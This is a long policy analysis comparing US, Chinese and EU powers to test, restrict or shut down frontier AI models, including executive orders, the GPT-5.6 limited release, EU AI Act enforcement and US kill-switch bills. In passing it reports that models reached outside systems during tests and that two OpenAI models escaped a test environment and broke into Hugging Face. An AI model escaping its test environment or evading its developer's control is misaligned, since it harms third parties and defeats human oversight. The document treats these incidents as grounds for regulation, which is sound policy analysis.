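President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce acted against Anthropic. The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. A model above a certain threshold would become a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

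Officials also had to design a voluntary framework. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can use it to:

- ask whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

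The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no limit on the partner stage and doesn't specify what happens if officials find a danger or want more time. Since the scheme is voluntary, the default presumably favours the developer, as it favours the sponsor of a new drug trial. But the sponsor can rely on a binding regulation, whereas the executive order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

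The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This wording creates no new licensing power, but it is narrower than the bar on licensing that a White House official later described. A separate clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, so Commerce could use export controls ten days later without contradicting the order's text, even though the two policies looked odd together.

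The Congressional Research Service identified three ways dangerous models could escape review. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or 30 days may be too short. Because the benchmark focuses on hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws might fall below the threshold. The Service also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could attract attackers.

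### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a similar process before the framework existed. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

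OpenAI's own results partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks.

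On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had to approve each customer, which OpenAI had not expected. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, company executives said they sent the government a list and got feedback, but could not share details of how the White House was deciding.

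CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that the companies alone decided timing and scope.

That is probably right as a matter of law. But OpenAI had publicly objected to the arrangement, then submitted its customer list anyway and waited. Commerce had also just forced a competitor's models offline. Like Sarepta, which paused shipments of Elevidys at the FDA's request, OpenAI had reasons to comply that had little to do with whether the request was justified.

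The limited release still did less damage than the Fable 5 order. No business yet relied on GPT-5.6, so customers waited for a new tool instead of losing one they were using. OpenAI also had time to plan, and the partners' use of the model could show whether its safeguards blocked too much legitimate work. OpenAI objected to making this process routine, warning that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend networks.

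### What reporters learned of the framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. It went through the document with leading companies the next day but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The second term could cover much more than hacking, the only ability the executive order mentions when it describes the threshold. Several officials take part in each review, so no single office is clearly responsible for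 the result.

During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. "Employees" would have limited access, but the sources did not make clear whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit on access matters more than the delay to sales, because companies use unreleased models for their own work. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in July's break-in at another company, so restricting internal use would address a danger that testing only for public release can miss.

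Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing late is more accurate, because a developer can change an early version a good deal before launch, but it also takes up time when the model could be on the market. If a new model would lead the market for 120 days before a competitor overtook it, a 30-day review that started when the model was ready would use up a quarter of that lead. A review of an earlier version could run alongside the company's own final work. Testing early and then checking the final version for a few days would avoid most of the delay, but only if the two versions were similar.

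The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should restrict them once released. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told the industry they might include such models later. The exclusion is backwards on safety grounds, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

There are practical reasons for excluding open models. Nolan notes that the ones that worry Washington most come from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These companies are unlikely to volunteer for an NSA benchmark, and reviewing only American open models would slow them down but not their Chinese competitors. That would be a serious objection to a compulsory review, but it is a weak reason not to offer a voluntary one to American developers who want it.

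### The dispute over secrecy

Few critics object to a classified benchmark. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to do well or badly on them, and a list of the hacking tasks that most concern the NSA would help hackers. The dispute is about the procedure: which models are covered, how long each step takes, who decides, and what happens after a bad result. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

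Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the document is still changing. National security is a much better reason to withhold the benchmark than to withhold a timetable. Ongoing changes would justify publishing a version marked as provisional. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to share a document widely merely because it was unclassified.

The public heard about GPT-5.6's review almost daily but could not read the rules for it. The FDA, by contrast, keeps a drug company's application confidential but publishes its review rules, so the company knows the deadline and the grounds for a hold before it files.

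On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked the president to release the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts. They argued that the public was entitled to the standards, requirements and structure, especially when officials could deny people access to a model, and that Congress needed the same information to write a law. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the framework.

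Smaller developers also complain that the rules were hidden from them. Those not invited to the August briefing did not know whether the framework would cover their models or whether they could submit one. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Others point out that developers outside the framework avoid a month's delay, which helps them catch up. Both effects are possible, and it is too early to tell which is larger. The complaint about hidden rules is stronger, because the three largest developers helped revise a draft that their smaller competitors could not see.

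### Voluntary testing or licensing in disguise

A month before the executive order, Ball and Frazier (2026) made the best case for a voluntary system in *Kicking the Tires*. They proposed that developers give CAISI a new model two or three weeks before general release, but doubted that the president could require this. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used to demand test results, mainly lets the government direct and support production for national defence. Its information-gathering power is meant for finding weak points in supply chains, and they thought that using it to make a company hand over a model would stretch it too far.

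They also thought compulsion was unnecessary, because no developer wants to release an untested model and see it blamed for a wave of cyberattacks, especially just before an election. If CAISI found a serious threat, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which could draw on an emergency fund to help public bodies and companies repair their systems. The UK AI Security Institute had already found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours.

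In Ball and Frazier's plan, the test gives defenders a head start but does not decide whether the model can be released. That is the plan's main attraction. The June process departed from the plan because officials influenced who could have GPT-5.6, and because Ball and Frazier had wanted objective, publicly disclosed evaluations rather than a classified benchmark. The faults of the June process are therefore a poor argument against the plan. The plan's weakness is that it relies on reputation, which restrains a famous company more than an obscure one that is desperate to catch up. Ball and Frazier's survey of the president's powers also omitted export controls. When the Commerce Department used them five weeks later, it did not force anyone to accept testing, but it made refusing look riskier.

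The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the result is "a licensing system in disguise" and worse than an open one. Cato dislikes FDA-style approval for AI too, but a regulator acting under a statute has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, consider criticism and allow appeals, and Congress can limit what the regulator does. By contrast, nobody outside the private talks knew what had made Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what had then made them safe enough.

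Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before release, and Commerce shut the model down anyway. Cato's inference from this case that companies which refuse testing will face retaliation goes beyond the evidence. The case shows that agreeing to testing did not protect the company, which is arguably a better reason to want a statute. A drug maker that wins approval can normally keep selling until the FDA has completed a formal process, but OpenAI got no such assurance about GPT-5.6.

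Cato also describes the FDA generously. The agency can halt a drug trial for months without a hearing, though the trial's sponsor gets written reasons and an answer to its response, both by fixed deadlines. Those two protections would be easy to add to a voluntary framework without creating a licensing system. Congress is considering bills that would go further and make access compulsory.

### The White House Accord

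By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of those three companies, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

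1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. an external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls independently;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord covers dangers that testing only at release would miss, since a model can break into another company's network while it is still being trained or tested. But the Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

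It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

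The auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably check, which is an awkward order. Each company will choose its own auditor and set its own standards. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but the law specifies what accounts must contain. Without a common standard, a clean report on one developer may mean much less than one on another.

### Security assessment and filing in China

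China's Interim Measures for generative AI have been in force since 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization", in the translation Carvao quotes. In practice, this covers almost every chatbot open to the public in mainland China. The rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally or for research.

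The provider first tests its own service and submits the results, with documents on its training data and safeguards, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial officials review the file and try out the service. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to the national office, which can test the service again before issuing a filing number. A product that merely connects to a model already on file needs only a simpler local registration.

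China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of others' rights, and inaccurate answers in fields where reliability matters. Assessors draw questions at random from banks that the provider maintains.

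| Questions | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| General questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The test in the last row would be useful to any regulator because it penalises developers who pass the other tests by making the model refuse nearly everything. Anthropic published no comparable figure for the filter it added to Fable 5.

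The other pass marks would be poorly suited to the dangers that CAISI examines. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable when the concern is what a chatbot usually tells the public, but a hacker needs only one method that works. The Chinese assessment is compulsory and has numerical thresholds, but it mostly tests content. Carvao similarly distinguishes a Chinese system tied to information control from an American one framed around security, though both governments want to examine models before public release.

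By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, 238 of them during that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. The regulator publishes the names of services that pass, so customers can check them, but it does not publish a list of refusals.

The wait is harder to predict because the Interim Measures set no deadline for the security assessment. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, by contrast, give officials 30 working days to register an algorithm once the documents are complete. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the firm had failed its first review for reasons that were not very clear. It asked other companies for advice, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months.

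The Interim Measures contain no appeal procedure for a firm that is refused. Chinese law generally lets companies ask a higher authority to reconsider an official decision, or challenge it in court, but few would want to sue the regulator that controls their access to the market. The word "filing" may also weaken their position. Chinese officials who refuse a *licence* must explain why in writing and tell the applicant how to challenge the refusal, whereas a filing is formally just a notification. OpenAI would have had similar difficulty contesting the limits on GPT-5.6, because the White House denied having made any decision.

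## European powers to restrict an AI system or model

European authorities had no power to block ChatGPT's release in November 2022, whereas China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot from the public by withholding a filing number. Four months after the release, however, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used a privacy order to force ChatGPT offline in Italy. The EU has since adopted the AI Act, which lets authorities restrict AI products directly. Under rules in force since August 2026, the European Commission can also keep a general-purpose model off the market before opening formal proceedings against the developer.

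### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that strangers might also have seen names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy while the authority investigated.

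Most of the grounds had little to do with the bug. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four alleged breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for training models on the data, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and ChatGPT had no age check, although OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13.

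The order took effect without a prior hearing as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The company had 20 days to respond. The president had acted alone under an urgent procedure, and the order would lapse unless the full four-member board confirmed it within a month, as Il Foglio (2023) reported. The board met OpenAI's executives by video on 5 April, six days after the order. It confirmed the order on 8 April.

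Benedetto (2023) quotes a message in which the lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the order did not explain why the matter was too urgent to wait for the board. The objection is strong, because EU law normally requires an authority to hear a firm before acting against it, and ChatGPT had already been online for four months with most of the faults the Garante complained of. A few days' notice would have done little harm. The ban also did nothing about the data already used in training, since the same model kept answering questions about Italians for users elsewhere.

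The Garante explained more clearly how OpenAI could get the ban lifted. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to that use and correct or delete false information, and ask users their age. The ban would stop applying once OpenAI carried out those seven measures, with no further decision from the Garante. By contrast, a drug company under a clinical hold has to wait for the FDA's answer even after fixing the problem.

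OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had complied, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. OpenAI still could not correct false information, but the Garante had agreed to accept deletion where correction was technically impossible.

The remaining two measures, due after the service resumed, went less smoothly. OpenAI had to run a public information campaign with content agreed in advance, but it placed newspaper notices and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer without consulting the Garante. The Garante objected and later called OpenAI's further plans inadequate. Once the ban ended, OpenAI lost a strong reason to act quickly.

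### How the fine failed in court

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. A Rome court suspended the fine the following March, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The decision then disappeared from the Garante's website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

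In March 2026 the judge annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with a single EU base normally answers to that country's data protection authority. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened its case for a fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements completed before that date. The judge held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland, because only a final decision fixes which authority is competent. The judge therefore did not examine OpenAI's other nine objections (Tribunale di Roma (2026)).

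PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* stresses that the court did not find OpenAI innocent. The court also did not rule on the 2023 ban that took ChatGPT offline, since OpenAI had challenged only the fine and the campaign. The judgment left open whether the suspicions behind the ban were correct. A quick challenge to the ban might have settled that, but OpenAI could restore its service sooner by complying.

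The ruling does not prevent another emergency order. The judge noted that the GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures when it urgently needs to protect people's rights. Such measures can last at most three months, a firmer limit than the 2023 order had.

### The order against DeepSeek

The Garante began by sending DeepSeek questions about its chatbot on 28 January 2025 and giving it 20 days to answer, according to Lewis Silkin's *DeepSeek racing ahead with innovation leaving data protection compliance in the dust* (2025). DeepSeek replied the next day that it did not operate in Italy, had removed its app from Italian stores and was not subject to the GDPR.

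The Garante found that the website still worked in Italy and that existing users could log in. On 30 January the full board ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) cites an inadequate privacy policy available only in English, the storage of data in China, the lack of an EU representative, and DeepSeek's failure to answer the main questions.

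Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek got a chance to respond, and the evidence against its main defence was simple and convincing. But the Garante called the restriction "definitive" and also described it as an urgent measure pending an investigation. It declared the processing unlawful the same day it announced the investigation. It did not list any steps that would end the ban, so a company that wanted to comply would have had less guidance than OpenAI had. DeepSeek could appeal to an Italian court within 60 days.

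The order also covered only DeepSeek's own service. Other companies could still run its open-weight models on their own computers and offer them to Italians. This limit made sense for a privacy order, since DeepSeek would not receive those users' data, but it would have been a serious gap if the model itself were dangerous.

### Restricting an AI system

The AI Act covers dangers well beyond privacy. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it applies to developers whether or not they have a base in the EU. DeepSeek's argument that it had not entered the Italian market would therefore depend on whether it had in fact done so. The Act treats an AI system, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications, separately from the general-purpose model that may run inside it.

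National market surveillance authorities oversee most systems. Articles 79 and 81 set out the procedure:

1. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set time, at most 15 working days.
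3. If the firm does not do enough, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It must notify the Commission and the other member states.
4. The usual EU objection procedure for unsafe products follows. The other countries have three months to object, and if one does, the Commission decides within six months of the notification.

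For practices that the Act bans, the last two periods are only 30 and 60 days. The provisional measure stays in force throughout, so a firm could lose six months of sales in one country before the Commission decides that the authority was wrong. The firm can go to a national court before then.

Under this procedure, the authority must find both a danger and a breach of the Act. Article 82 makes an exception for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education and policing. An authority can order changes to a dangerous system in this category, or its removal, even if the system complies with the Act.

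For now, that exception has little effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It left Articles 79 to 82 unchanged, but until the high-risk rules apply, national authorities can use those articles mainly against banned practices and breaches of transparency duties, such as failing to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

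The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards need not be perfect, but they must match the state of the art, demonstrably reduce the risk, and allow for foreseeable ways around them. This last requirement gives a regulator a legal test for a jailbreak, which Anthropic and the US government lacked in June.

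### Who would now decide about ChatGPT

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office, rather than Italy, has been the authority that would decide whether to restrict ChatGPT under the AI Act (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The Omnibus gave the Office exclusive control over most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and over systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

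A national authority that suspects a problem can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. By contrast, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT ten days after a bug exposed user data. Having a single decision-maker avoids conflicting bans across the 27 member states, but it also prevents one national authority from acting before the others, as Austria and Denmark did over the AstraZeneca vaccine.

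The AI Office must notify a country's authority before restricting a system there, but it does not need the authority's consent. It must give the firm its preliminary findings before formally deciding that the firm has broken the Act, and it can accept binding promises from the firm instead of making that decision. It must publish any decision that finds a breach or accepts promises, and name the firm. The Office can also restrict a system under its general market surveillance powers, but the duty to publish does not clearly cover such an order.

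### Restricting a general-purpose model

The Commission alone enforces the Act against the makers of general-purpose models. These powers took effect in August 2026, but models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

An inquiry may begin when the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a danger. The Commission can demand documents, and it can test a model if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a "systemic risk", which is a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely. If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the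 Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

The Act allows mitigation to be required only where there is a serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, withdrawal and recall, the strongest of these measures, only have to meet the vaguer general test of being "necessary and appropriate". Under the principle of proportionality, a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for mitigation.

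| | National authority, AI system | AI Office, AI system | Commission, general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger for a restriction | A breach that the firm has not corrected | A breach of the Act | A breach, or a serious systemic risk |
| Time to respond to a planned restriction | Ten working days, unless urgent | Ten working days, unless urgent | Ten working days, unless urgent |
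| Highest fine for a large firm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Court | National courts | EU courts | EU courts |

The higher of the two amounts applies. The 7% limit is only for banned practices, and most other breaches carry the same 3% limit as breaches by model developers. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine set by the AI Office or the Commission.

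The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and anything else the developer's own staff can use. It can also make the developer stop recording the tests, to keep the questions secret. Outside testers must be independent, and the Commission must check whether they have had contracts with any developer in the past 12 months. Such a check would have been useful in June, because Amazon had conflicting interests when it reported on Fable 5.

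A developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in at most 50 pages plus evidence. It can see the Commission's file only after those findings are issued. Outside lawyers and technical experts may read nearly all of the file unredacted, but the developer's own employees may not. This protects other companies' secrets but excludes the engineers best able to spot a mistake in the tests. The law firm CMS, commenting on the draft in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), contrasted the breadth of the Commission's access with the "tightly structured" rights of defence.

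### What a developer must do before release

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 arithmetic operations, so the Commission may hear of the model months before its release. The Act presumes that models above this threshold pose systemic risk. Their developers must test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Every developer of a general-purpose model, apart from some that release open models, must also keep technical documents and give the businesses that build on its model the information they need.

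The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out specific steps for meeting these duties. It is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Before release, a signatory writes a general safety framework stating which risks it will accept, and then a report on the particular model. The report must cover at least weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. The signatory must also bring in outside testers, unless it can show that the model is as safe as an earlier one or it cannot find qualified evaluators.

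The developer, not the AI Office, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under the developer's own framework, and may release the model if so. It must send the report to the Office by the day of release, or up to 15 working days later if it provides a shorter version first. The Office does not have to reply, and a model could reach millions of users before an official has read the report. An American drug sponsor, by contrast, must wait 30 days to see whether the FDA objects.

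The Act requires prior checks for a few high-risk systems, mainly in biometrics, once those rules apply. Where the AI Office supervises such a system, the Omnibus makes the Commission responsible for the checks, which approved testing bodies carry out on its behalf.

### Stopping a model before the investigation ends

The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026 according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, contains one power that could turn early notification into a real barrier to release. Under Article 5(3), the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It needs two things:

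- an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects;
- evidence that, at first sight, the developer has broken the Act.

The second condition makes this power narrower than the one Commerce used in June, when it did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule. The difference may be small in practice, because developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission could often treat a developer's failure to address a serious danger as a breach.

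The developer has little protection. The 21 days and the right to see the file apply to the later proceedings, which the Commission has no deadline to open. In an urgent case, the Commission can issue the order before the hearing. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish an interim order, and Article 5(3) does not require the order to expire. The EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission a similar power over online platforms, but requires each interim order to last for a specified period, renewable if necessary.

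The power may also lack a proper legal basis. The Parliament and Council included a similar power in the Digital Services Act itself, but the AI Act has no equivalent article for models. It only authorised the Commission to write rules on how to conduct evaluations, and on the arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A power to keep a product off the market does not fit easily into either category. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the new rule only explains how to do so in an emergency. That is plausible, but Article 93 provides for requests backed by fines, not interim orders based on prima facie evidence.

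A developer that received such an order could ask the EU courts to suspend it, and would probably raise this argument first. The powers had been in force for only four months by December 2026, so for now their limits depend more on the wording of the rules than on practice.

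## Bills that would let the US government block or shut down a model

The European Commission can already order a developer to keep a dangerous model off the market. In December 2026 the US Congress was still debating whether to create such a power, and the Commerce Department had used export controls instead. The proposals differ on whether a model needs government approval or the government can only object, and on whether an official or a judge should decide. Several leave it unclear what happens if the testers do not finish in time.

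### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Sponsors | Text and status in early December 2026 | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Introduced in the House in July | Homeland Security can order a shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan (Democrat); Obernolte (Republican) led the first version | First version introduced in the House in July; Trahan has since revised it | Commerce can issue emergency orders |
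| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft released, not yet introduced | Commerce can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Announced in the Senate on 3 December | A release needs approval |
| Secure AI Act | Warner (Democrat) | Introduced in the Senate in July | The NSA gets access but cannot block |
| Unnamed Senate bill | Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Klobuchar (Democrat) | No text by mid-September | Government can block some releases |
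| Anthropic's draft | None | Leaked in October; the company promised changes | A court can block a model |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut". The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help most of the sponsors in the table, though President Trump could still veto any bill it passes.

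Other proposals have fared no better. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal unveiled the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers using more than a set amount of computing power to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Opponents in Congress blocked a separate bill that would have given the government 45 days' access. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill switch bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect it to advance.

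### Shutdown orders from Homeland Security

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence first.

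The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents count. If both thresholds must be met, the law could miss a company that had trained a powerful model but not yet sold anything. That would be odd, since one of the models in the July break-in was unreleased.

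Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts or uses, and shut the whole system down. A company without these abilities could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. For a company at the revenue threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day, the larger penalty could be more than fourteen times its daily revenue.

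Officials could match the order to the danger by throttling a model's abilities, limiting who uses it, suspending it or shutting it down. The trigger is vaguer, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes it as certain emergencies, including a loss of control. An order would apparently stay in force during an appeal. This is normal for safety orders, but it makes a fast appeal as important as the right to appeal.

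A compulsory off switch is also a security risk, because an intruder or dishonest employee who gained control of it could cut off every hospital, bank and software firm that relies on the model. One reply is that companies largely have this switch already. Anthropic used its ordinary control over its own service to take Fable 5 offline for everyone within five hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter in June. The bill would require companies to keep that ability, and the company, not the government, would operate the switch. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, argues that no law currently guarantees that a developer can shut down a system it has lost control of.

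The reply is convincing for a model that customers use over the internet, especially if the company requires two people to authorise a shutdown. It is less convincing for the bill's requirement that companies preserve records after an incident, because those records would include the model's weights, and every extra copy could be stolen. A shutdown switch also cannot turn off copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

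### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the most detailed procedure. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

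The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Other duties in the bill depend on a developer's revenue and spending, but the emergency power covers any developer of such a model. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

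- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means only that the catastrophic risk is "present or impending". Because the word describes the risk rather than the harm, a model that might contribute to a disaster in three years arguably poses a "present" risk today. Judge Corcoran's test in the phenformin case would limit the power much better, because it requires a substantial likelihood of serious harm before ordinary proceedings could finish.

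The definition would also have shaped the argument over Fable 5. The bill excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, but only if the source is not another general-purpose AI model, so Anthropic could not have used that exclusion by showing that GPT-5.5 found the same software flaws. It could still have argued that help anyone can get from a downloadable Chinese model is "publicly available", and so is not the kind of help the bill covers. A court would have to decide between these readings, unless the sponsors changed the bill to compare a model with what attackers can already get from any source.

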